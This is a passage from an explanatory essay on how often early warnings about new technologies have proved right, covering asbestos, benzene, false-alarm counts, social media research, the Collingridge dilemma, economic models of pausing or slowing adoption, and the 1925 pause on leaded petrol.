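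The failure of earlier predictions of lasting mass unemployment is some reason to doubt that AI will leave most workers permanently idle, though it is no comfort to someone whose own trade may collapse, as the handloom weavers' did. Those predictions failed largely because displaced workers or their children found other work that machines could not do. Their failure is therefore reassuring about AI only to the extent that such work will still exist.

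## How often have early warnings been right?

Anyone who discounts a new warning because earlier ones failed needs to know how many did fail. Nobody has counted all warnings about technology, but researchers have made partial counts for health and environmental hazards, from opposite starting points. For new media, they have mostly studied why people are afraid rather than whether those fears are right.

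### Warnings that governments ignored

The best-known collection of neglected warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its editors chose 14 well-known hazards whose effects scientists by then understood fairly well. They asked each contributor when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, and what this cost. A second volume, published in 2013, added cases such as mercury, DDT and leaded petrol.

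The delays were often very long. Here are three of the original 14 hazards.

| Hazard | First warning | First limits | Ban or strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British dust rules (33 years) | 1998, British ban (100 years) |
| Benzene | 1897 | 1946, voluntary American limit (49 years) | 1987, American legal limit of 1 part per million (90 years) |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1977, American ban in aerosols (3 years) | 1990, treaty amendment to end production (16 years) |

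In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work in 1906, and by 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. But the British government did not survey the workforce until the late 1920s, when its inspectors found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Dust rules followed in 1931, but the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Meanwhile, scientists established that asbestos also caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that a few months' exposure can cause.

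Some of that century was spent learning about the harm. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, and by then factories have usually become less dusty, so employers can always say that the bad figures reflect old conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". But Deane had already suggested what kind of death statistics would help, and officials could have collected them decades earlier. An estimate made for Greenpeace suggests that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims, out of an expected 52,600.

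A legal fight took up almost all of the last ten years before the final American rule on benzene, a solvent that damages bone marrow. A 1977 study found that exposed workers had five to ten times the usual risk of leukaemia, and the American workplace safety agency ordered a limit of 1 part per million the same year. The oil industry challenged the limit in court. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency must first show a significant risk, and the final rule came only in 1987. In *Benzene*, Infante cites an estimate that this delay will eventually cause 275 deaths from leukaemia and multiple myeloma, another cancer. He led the 1977 study and co-wrote the estimate.

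The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most contributors to its collection took part in the events they describe. The chapter on CFCs and related gases, for instance, was written by Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole. A more serious limitation is that all 14 hazards in the collection turned out to be harmful, so it can show that governments ignored correct warnings, but not how often warnings are correct.

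Hindsight also lengthens the intervals, because they are measured from the earliest warning that proved correct. For asbestos, that warning came in 1898, when it was one concern among many. Deane listed asbestos as one of four dusty trades that had come under observation that year, and she was warning about lung damage, since nobody yet suspected cancer.

The editors looked for false alarms by inviting industry representatives to submit cases in which governments had taken precautions that proved unnecessary. Some people recommended an American publication with about 25 examples, but after a closer look, they would not put forward even the strongest half-dozen.

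### Counting the false alarms

The 2013 volume contains another attempt, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* by Hansen and Tickner. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, collecting 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

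Only four cases passed. The categories come from the chapter, and the numbers from adding up its list of cases.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Other risks ignored by those who called it a false alarm | 7 | Hair dye and certain cancers |
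| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The US government required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, by a mechanism that does not seem to work in humans. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for years after they had reason to think it safe for consumers. The other two false alarms were not about new technology. In 1971 officials had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force. In 1976 swine flu infected soldiers at an army base, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, which was several times more common among the vaccinated. One adviser had suggested making the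 vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic.

Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms in 88 cases and conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The figure depends heavily on their definition, which counts a false alarm only if a government imposed restrictions because of it. The MMR scare persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children, and large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. It is missing from the four only because no government restricted the vaccine. This definition suits a study of over-regulation, but it leaves out some of the clearest mistakes that matter when judging how far to trust critics.

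The 32 uncertain cases matter even more. Regulators can rarely be confident that something is harmless, so a mistaken warning may stay in this category for decades. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, which would move at least one case towards the false alarms. Silicone breast implants are harder to classify. American regulators restricted them in 1992 over fears of immune disease, then allowed them back on the market in 2006 after large studies did not confirm those fears. Doctors later linked some textured implants to a rare lymphoma, which the original critics had not warned about.

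The 28 "real" risks are open to challenge too. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the count, Cox (2007) argues that the criteria label uncertain risks as real even when no harm has been demonstrated. Under one criterion, reported statistical associations counted as proven causes, and under another, deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions counted as true values. The list includes benzene in Perrier mineral water, for example. Benzene is dangerous, but its presence in a bottle does not show that the dose could hurt anyone.

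Here is how the share of false alarms changes with the counting rule.

| Counting rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's rule, all cases | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Only cases judged either real or false | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| The same, plus all 11 unregulated alarms as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| The same, plus the 32 uncertain cases, half of them false | 31 | 75 | 41% |

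The third row understates how often critics were right, because some unregulated alarms were justified. For example, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women. The last row assumes an even split that nobody has tested. If Cox is right about the "real" risks, every share should be higher.

None of these percentages is a base rate for warnings in general. Most of the cases came from authors looking for examples of excessive caution, so false alarms should be unusually common among them. Many of the cases nevertheless involved real or unresolved risks, which is decent evidence that governments seldom regulate a wholly imaginary danger. But governments usually act only after much evidence has built up, and the lists omit alarms that everyone has forgotten.

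### Do people fear whatever they did not grow up with?

Fears about new media are harder to assess. Few governments banned novels or the radio, so there is little regulation to count. Critics also often said that a medium would corrupt the young, which is harder to test than a claim about cancer.

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, looked for a psychological cause. In November 2019 they asked 202 people online what was causing the decline of the young. They compiled a list of 24 technologies and social changes from the answers and from historical complaints. The next month they showed the list to 1,500 American adults, selected to resemble the national population. Participants ticked the items they thought were contributing to the decline of today's youth, and the items they had experienced while growing up.

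About 73% blamed social media, 31% television, 5% radio and 2% novels. People generally blamed newer items more. They were also 56% more likely to blame something if they had not grown up with it. Because the researchers compared each person's answers about different items, this difference does not simply reflect older people's gloomier view of the young.

The 56% probably overstates the effect of experience. It corresponds to a gap of about nine percentage points, which shrinks to about four after adjusting for how widely each item was feared. In an earlier manuscript, Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that the link is largely correlational, since people who liked a technology were more likely to take it up. They also report that 66% of people who grew up with social media thought it was corrupting the young, so unfamiliarity can't account for most of that worry. The questionnaire also told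 participants that children today "appear to be in decline" before asking why, which may have led some to blame things they would not otherwise have worried about.

Experience can also mislead people in the other direction. A researcher who co-wrote the asbestos chapter visited factories in the 1980s, where workers pointed to retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party as proof that the dust was safe. That evidence left out the workers who had died. An adult who watched a lot of television as a child and turned out well is the same kind of evidence.

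The psychologist Amy Orben compares fears about social media with fears about radio. In 1941 an American paediatrician studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio crime dramas and horror films. Orben calls the pattern a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", after the king in Greek myth condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever. A new medium alarms parents, and politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists have no general theory, so they start almost from scratch. Before they can give a good answer, a newer medium arrives and attention shifts to it.

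Orben's complaint is mainly about the research, not the fears themselves. If she is right, nobody showed that radio was harmless to children in the 1940s; people just stopped asking when television arrived. The record on media would then consist largely of abandoned questions, which are not evidence for or against the critics. Orben wants psychologists to produce better evidence faster. Slowing the technology would also give them more time to study each medium, though they could waste that time if they kept starting from scratch.

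### Social media

Critics of social media spoke up early. In 2009 the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield told the House of Lords that social networking sites might leave young people with short attention spans and little empathy. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge linked smartphones and social media to a rise in depression among American teenagers. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* made that case at greater length in 2024.

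Others saw another moral panic. *Social media and moral panics* groups these fears with earlier ones about penny dreadfuls (cheap Victorian thrillers), pinball and comic books. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being between adolescents. Eating potatoes had nearly as strong an association with well-being, a detail that journalists picked up and Future repeated. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied in 2020 that such analyses underestimated the harm. One problem is that screen time includes television and homework as well as Instagram.

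An average can also hide a serious harm to a few people. Suppose, as an invented example, that social media lowers the well-being of one teenager in 50 by a full standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which most studies could not detect.

Recent research has not settled the dispute. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child used social media more than usual, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, whereas a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This is the order critics would expect. But University of Manchester researchers followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and reported in January 2026 that heavier use of social media did not predict later anxiety or depression.

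Experiments are better at testing cause and effect. In a study of about 35,000 American users, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid some to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. These effects are real but small, and the participants were adults. An experiment on individuals also can't show what would happen if all of a teenager's friends left at once.

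Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. By mid-January 2026, the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, though many teenagers got round the checks. The rule has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can yet say whether it has made Australian teenagers healthier. Researchers will also have trouble finding a comparison group because the rule applies nationwide.

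Court cases have revealed more about how social media companies behaved than about how their products affect the average teenager. According to filings made public in November 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a study in 2020 in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and says the study's method was flawed. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. A jury decides whether a company harmed a particular person or broke a particular law, so neither verdict shows that social media caused the general rise in teenage depression.

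Critics of social media now have a strong case on some specific points, such as companies' failure to protect children from sexual exploitation. Their broadest claim, that social media has damaged a generation's mental health, is still unproven.

### Which kinds of warning have a good record?

The answer depends a great deal on what the warning is about.

| Kind of warning | Record | Main weakness |
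|---|---|---|
| Toxic exposure | Good when doctors or inspectors have seen people fall ill | Weaker when it rests on animal tests or a single small study |
| Accident | Good at identifying what can go wrong | Poor at saying how often it will |
| Jobs | Good for particular trades | Poor for lasting mass unemployment |
| Morals and attention | Mostly missing | Vague predictions, changing values and abandoned research |
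| Catastrophe | Missing | Nobody could look back on the worst outcomes |

Critics were right that boilers would burst and that cars would kill pedestrians. Scientific American's *In Defense of Outrage over New Technology* adds that they were right about mobile phones distracting drivers, and says these drivers kill thousands of people a year. It is much harder to predict how often accidents will happen, for officials as well as for critics. In 1975 an official American study put the chance of a nuclear accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between one in 250 and one in 25,000 per year of reactor operation. That is a hundredfold range, and the estimate left out human error.

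The record on jobs is split because some warnings concern a single trade, such as handloom weaving, and others a whole economy.

Past cases can offer little help in judging warnings of catastrophe, except as examples of how people checked them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. There was no record of how often such fears had come true, so his colleagues calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, and concluded before the first test that it could not. They could do this because they already understood the physics fairly well. Without a theory that good, a warning of catastrophe is much harder to confirm or dismiss in advance.

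## When does waiting teach a society enough to be worth it?

The record of past warnings is too patchy for officials to judge from it whether to believe a new one. They could delay the technology until they know more, but people would go without its benefits, so waiting is worthwhile only if it leads to a better decision. That depends mainly on whether anyone can discover the harm without putting the technology into use, and whether people can give the technology up once they know about the harm.

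### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change only while its effects are unknown. It is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies make decisions about technology. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote in 1980, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work.

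Collingridge's dilemma resembles the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology changes faster than law. A faster parliament would ease the pacing problem but would not solve the dilemma, because its members would still not know what to prohibit.

Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) against the view that governments should step in early, while a technology is still easy to change. He says precaution disrupts learning, because people improve by trial and error and restrictions reduce the number of trials. On this view, officials who act early usually don't know which harm to prevent, and by preventing use they also prevent the experience that would have shown them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article that cites Thierer, likewise argues that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the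 justification for it.

The objection is strong for harms that appear quickly, but weaker for asbestos, because the century of factory experience with it harmed workers. Societies can also learn about harms without experiencing them first. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs from chemistry 11 years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer.

### Keeping a technology correctable

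Collingridge (1980) didn't think officials could foresee much. In *The social control of technology*, he advised them to stop trying to predict better and instead preserve their ability to change a technology even after it had spread.

As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge assumed that people will make mistakes, so he thought they should prefer decisions where they would discover a mistake quickly, correct it cheaply and lose little in the meantime. If nobody rides, a town can sell 20 buses, but it can't recover the money it spent digging a metro. Collingridge favored many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs over high ones, and keeping several alternatives available. He found the opposite qualities in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which take a lot of money and years of preparation before anyone can see how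 well they work.

Some large commitments even hide their own mistakes. Planners who fear blackouts forecast high growth in electricity demand and build big power stations to meet it. Plentiful supply encourages people to use more, so the forecast comes true, and the planners never discover that a smaller system would have been enough. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Competition can make this worse, because rivals race to improve one design and stop exploring others.

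Keeping technologies easy to correct has disadvantages. Small units lack the economies of scale that make large ones attractive, and some problems need large, fast changes. Genus and Stirling concede that climate change is awkward for an approach based on small steps. Collingridge also thought that trial and error needs several interest groups that share power, each with a veto. That would give critics a say, but incumbents could use their veto to block the correction of an entrenched technology as easily as the introduction of a new one.

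His advice implies that a city able to withdraw a technology in a week has little reason to introduce it slowly. Slowing down matters more when rapid spread would make the technology hard to withdraw.

### Where the dilemma is mild and where it is severe

The dilemma is a tendency with many exceptions. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviews about 40 years of experience with environmental and safety risks, looking for cases in which governments had both enough knowledge and enough control. He describes three kinds of risk that governments have managed fairly well and three that have given them more trouble.

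| Kind of risk | What makes it easier or harder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier** | | |
| New technology, familiar harm | Scientists already know how the pollutant does damage | Exhaust from a new engine |
| Rare accidents in complex systems | The risk is hard to calculate, but operators can add layers of protection | Aviation |
| Dangerous research | Funders can withhold money, and the researchers know one another | Early genetic engineering |
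| **Harder** | | |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | Scientists need time to agree, and an established industry resists | CFCs and ozone |
| Harm that depends on behaviour | Effects appear as people find uses for the technology | Smartphones |
| Loosely defined technology | One name covers many activities with different risks | Synthetic biology |

Parson expects the discovery of a new way of causing harm to predict trouble better than the arrival of a new technology. If so, slowing everything new is poorly targeted. CFCs had been on sale for more than 40 years when chemists discovered the danger, and funding atmospheric chemistry in the 1950s might have done more good than delaying the sale of refrigerators.

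Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success. The radiation released at Three Mile Island in 1979 is estimated to have killed no one. The estimate for the public at Fukushima in 2011 is also close to zero, although the evacuation killed about 50 ill and elderly people. Parson admits that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. A good safety record also doesn't address Collingridge's complaint that nuclear plants are expensive to abandon if a country changes its mind.

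For the harder risks, Parson recommends acting earlier and on weaker evidence, with rules that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. This partly answers Thierer, since regulators can correct a rule they first wrote knowing little. But rules can become entrenched too. A company that has paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it because it hinders new competitors. Parson's plan would also shift some power from elected politicians to technical experts, which he acknowledges is a drawback.

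### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists call the benefit of postponing a commitment until more is known "option value". An owner who is unsure about demolishing an old house can still demolish it next year, but can't undo a demolition. Simply comparing the value of the house with that of the empty plot leaves out this benefit of waiting.

In this invented example, people could use a new technology for ten years. Full use brings a benefit of 10 a year, but there is a 20% chance that it also does harm of 60 a year, for a net loss of 50 a year. Future years count as much as present ones.

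On average, each period of full use is worth 10 − (0.2 × 60) = −2, so a society that could never learn whether the technology is harmful should refuse it and get zero. But suppose it learns this after the first period. There is an 80% chance that the technology is harmless, in which case people can enjoy it for the nine remaining periods. If it is harmful, they stop, provided they can. The later periods are then worth 0.8 × 9 × 10 = 72.

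| Choice | First period | Later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use now, irreversible | −2 | 9 × −2 = −18 | **−20** |
| Full use now, reversible | −2 | 72 | **70** |
| Wait one period while study finds the truth | 0 | 72 | **72** |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then start full, reversible use | 0 | −2 + (0.8 × 8 × 10) = 62 | **62** |
| Reversible trial by 10% of people, which reveals the truth | 0.1 × −2 = −0.2 | 72 | **71.8** |

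Waiting for the study gains people 92 if they can't give the technology up, because they avoid committing themselves to ten periods of possible harm, but only 2 if they can. If the study reveals nothing, waiting leaves them worse off by 8, because they run the same risk a period later and have one period fewer to enjoy a safe technology. The 10% trial does almost as well as the successful study, and it works even when only use can reveal the harm.

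If the chance of harm is halved to 10% and nothing else changes, full use is worth 4 a period on average, so even irreversible use looks worthwhile, with a total of 40. Waiting for a successful study is still better, because it is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. The difference of 41 is the option value that a society would lose by committing itself early. But if use is reversible, starting at once is worth 4 + 81 = 85, which beats both waiting (81) and the trial (81.4). Starting at once becomes the best choice when the chance of harm falls below one in six, because use in the first period then brings an average gain.

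The assumption that people will learn the truth after one period is optimistic. If the harm took five periods to show, full reversible use at the original 20% risk would lose 10 over those periods and then have an expected gain of 40, so it would be worth only 30. The 10% trial would be worth 39. So for slow harms like those of asbestos, a trial has a bigger advantage over full use, but people also have to put up with the trial for longer.

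### Why might a faster technology call for slower adoption?

A real economy can adopt a technology in some sectors before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how quickly it should adopt one that speeds up economic growth but might also cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't stop using it.

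The model uses these quantities, with the values from their main example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Yearly output of a sector using the old or the new technology | Equal at the start |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth of each technology | 2%, and either 2.6% or 3.8% |
| μ | Chance that a disaster will ever happen | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
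| η | Chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| ρ | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output loses value | 4% |

If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

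The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster will arrive and trap the sector. The brackets contain what the sector would then lose every year, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate converts this permanent, growing loss into a present value.

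Adoption should be gradual because the gain from switching grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, and each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming. That probability falls from 20% to 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until people are nearly sure that the technology is safe.

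Putting the example's values into the condition gives the share of sectors that should be using the technology.

| Years from the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Less than 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster technology should start slightly earlier, because it becomes useful sooner, but then proceed much more slowly. One reason is that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that delay matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. At 3.8% growth, a ten-year delay gives up about 2% of the technology's total discounted output, compared with 13% at 2.6%.

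This is a real argument for going slowly with a powerful technology, but the long timetable depends on pessimistic assumptions: that a trapped sector stays trapped forever, that nobody finds a remedy, and that the damage grows as fast as the technology. At 3.8% growth, the present value of permanent damage is 500 times the first year's damage, compared with 71 times at 2.6%. The timetable also assumes that the two technologies start out equally productive, so early adopters gain little. If the new technology began 35% more productive and grew at 2.6%, some sectors should adopt it at once, and all of them after about 32 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman say that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse, and that nobody has good estimates of the numbers.

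They also explain why firms would adopt too early: each firm counts only the damage it suffers itself. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use that greatly harms everyone else can be profitable. Their example is a social media platform that makes money from disinformation. A uniform tax can slow every sector but can't reverse the order. A ban on the most dangerous uses until a set date can, and they prove that some ban of this kind would improve on leaving firms alone. In this model, then, a society should hold back particular uses while others go ahead.

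### What if people learn only by using it?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, even if none do. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks that many harms come to light only through use. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), a draft of an article published in 2025, he shows how much the assumption matters.

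His model has two periods. The chance that people discover a harm in the first period equals their use of the technology as a share of full use, so they are certain to discover it at full use and can't discover it if they don't use the technology at all. The table shows how being able to learn changes the best speed in the first period, compared with a society that can't learn.

| How people learn | Reversible use | Irreversible use |
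|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Go faster | Go slower if the technology looked like a good bet, faster if it looked like a bad one |
| By study alone | No change | Go slower if it looked like a good bet, no change if it looked like a bad one |

People sometimes have reason to use a technology they expect to do more harm than good, because what they learn from using it is worth the initial loss. Suppose a period of use brings a benefit of b and might do damage of d. Over two periods, ignoring discounting, full reversible use is worth trying when the chance of harm is below 2b ÷ (b + d). (This corrects a sign error in the general formula in Gans's draft.) With the earlier numbers, b is 10 and d is 60, so the limit is 29%. Over ten periods, it rises to 67%, because people have longer to benefit from what they learn.

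Gans is right that people learn nothing from a pause if they can learn only through use. But his case for full speed also depends on small trials rarely exposing harm. In his model, a trial by 10% of people has only a 10% chance of exposing it. Suppose the same were true in the ten-period example. If the technology is harmless, the trial and the later full use bring 91. If it is harmful, the trial loses 5, and nine times out of ten people notice nothing, go on to full use and lose another 50 before they stop. The average is (0.8 × 91) − (0.2 × 50) = 62.8, which is less than the 70 from immediate full use. The trial would need more than about an 82% chance of exposing the harm to be better.

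Many real trials can include enough people to observe an injury that affects one user in 1,000. A trial with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of producing at least one such injury, though researchers still have to recognise the cause. That chance depends on the number of users in the trial, even if they are a tiny share of the eventual market. For an injury that affects one user in a million, the same chance would require three million users.

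Small trials are worst at finding harms that arise only when almost everybody uses a technology. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour once it is widely used. Study in advance works better for drugs, buildings and other physical products, because test results are a good guide to what will happen in ordinary use.

The reply to Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore strongest for harms that are social, quick to appear and easy to undo. Few harms are all three. For example, the harm from a change in how people get their news may appear only after years, when the old newspapers have closed and the change is hard to undo.

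Gans also recommends supporting several competing designs, so that society can switch to another if the leading one proves harmful. Collingridge likewise advised keeping options open. Being able to limit the damage afterwards helps too, for example through stronger cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs.

### Limits that move with the evidence

In both models, regulators can see the evidence as it arrives. In practice, a developer usually learns about its product first and may not share what it finds. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that would work tolerably well whatever the developer privately learns.

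They worry most about a long period in which nothing bad happens. Each quiet year raises the developer's confidence just enough for it to keep going. A regulator with the same evidence would stop, because the public would bear most of the harm from a disaster. An ordinary tax may not help, since a slightly more optimistic developer will pay it and carry on. They propose a hard quota, a fixed limit on how far the developer can go, combined with a one-off fee. Extra development below the limit is not taxed, so the developer stops early only when its own evidence is bad enough.

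A permanent quota would hold back technologies that turn out to be safe, so the regulator should raise the quota as evidence of safety builds up and lower it when the evidence gets worse. The regulator should base these changes only on its own knowledge, not on the developer's assurances. This makes expertise inside government very valuable, because a regulator without it has no good reason to change the quota.

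*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this to a world where people learn both from use and from the passage of time. The quota becomes a speed limit, a cap on how much a technology can grow in each period. This rule guarantees the best worst-case result. Of the rules that do so, it is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later without having promised to. This matters because developers have less reason to obey a limit they expect the regulator to abandon.

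A policy can have a good worst case without having a good average outcome. The proof assumes that nobody can reverse the technology's growth, and that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say what the cap should be or who should set it.

They do comment on one real proposal, a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. With hindsight, they think the proposal was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. That is a reasonable description of what happened up to June 2026, but hindsight is a poor test of whether waiting was wise. In the ten-period example, a society that waits will discover four times out of five that the technology was harmless. Waiting was still the right choice if using the technology was irreversible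 and studying it could show whether it was harmful.

### Pause, trial or full speed?

The best choice depends on what people can find out and what they can undo. A "good bet" here is a technology whose average benefit exceeds its average harm, given what people know now.

| Situation | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Study can reveal the harm, and use is hard to undo | Pause and study |
| Study can reveal the harm, and use is easy to undo | Full speed for a good bet, a pause for a bad one |
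| Only use can reveal the harm, but a small trial is enough | A trial, or full speed for a good bet that is easy to undo |
| Only widespread use can reveal the harm, and use is easy to undo | Full speed with close monitoring, unless the risk is very high |
| Only widespread use can reveal the harm, and use is hard to undo | Gradual expansion for a good bet; for a bad one, no use until someone finds a way to study or undo it |

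Trials can be worthwhile even when their effects are permanent. Suppose the 10% of people in the ten-period trial could never give up the technology. If it proved harmful, they would suffer for all ten periods, but the other 90% would be spared. The trial would be worth 62.8 on average, compared with −20 for irreversible use by everyone. That average does not account for whether the 10% agreed to the risk or whether anyone would compensate them.

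The table is only about learning, and leaves out the extra time that a slowdown can give displaced workers.

Critics can affect both how much people learn and how soon. The ten-period example assumes that people learn the truth automatically, but in practice somebody has to suspect a harm and look for it. Before release, outside scientists can suggest what to study. After release, workers and users may be the first to notice a problem. If critics cut the time needed to discover the truth from five periods to one, the value of full reversible use rises from 30 to 70 without any slowdown.

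Critics also raise false alarms. If society wrongly abandoned one safe technology in ten after the first period, the average loss would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 90 = 7.2. That is much less than the 40 gained from earlier discovery, so even fairly unreliable critics can be worth hearing. The loss would outweigh the gain if critics were wrong much more often, or if they brought the truth forward by only a few months. The calculation assumes that a mistaken ban is permanent, but officials can lift one when better evidence comes in.

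What people learn during a pause depends on who studies the technology. Collingridge worried about unequal funding for experts, official secrecy and fields where one authority dominates. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe worked for the makers of the lead additive in petrol. A pause on leaded petrol would have taught the public little if he had remained the main person studying it.

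## What happened when societies paused a technology on purpose?

American companies stopped selling leaded petrol for more than nine months in 1925 and 1926, while a committee of scientists considered whether it was safe. They then resumed sales, and leaded petrol stayed on the American market until the 1980s. Scientists and governments have since paused several other technologies, with very different results.

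### Leaded petrol, 1925–26

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engines from knocking. The first warning came in October 1922, before the new fuel went on sale, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that the head of the service's chemistry division opposed a study, saying that it might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel should show whether there was a risk.

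The government left the matter to the Bureau of Mines, which took General Motors' money for the research and later gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, a veto over what it published. In October 1924, 49 people were working with tetraethyl lead at a plant in New Jersey. Within five days, five of them had died and 35 had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. The day after the fifth death, the bureau announced that the fuel posed little danger to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned it anyway. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, Harvard's authority on industrial poisons, attacked the bureau's work and called for an independent investigation. The Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, also attacked that work.

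*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reports that sales of leaded gasoline stopped on 5 May 1925, after drivers had bought about 300 million gallons. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, who ran the Public Health Service, held a one-day conference of companies, unions and scientists. An Ethyl representative called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum. Henderson pointed out that the Surgeon General had no power to ban the fuel and could not even spend public money investigating it without Congress's agreement. The company therefore decided how long the pause lasted.

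The conference asked for a committee of independent scientists to report by 1 January if possible. The seven members examined 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 134 had driven or serviced cars that ran on leaded petrol, 57 had done the same work with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories full of lead dust. Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but the committee found no obvious lead poisoning among those who worked with the fuel. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, it relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, notes that independent researchers found far more lead in street air when they finally measured it in the 1960s.

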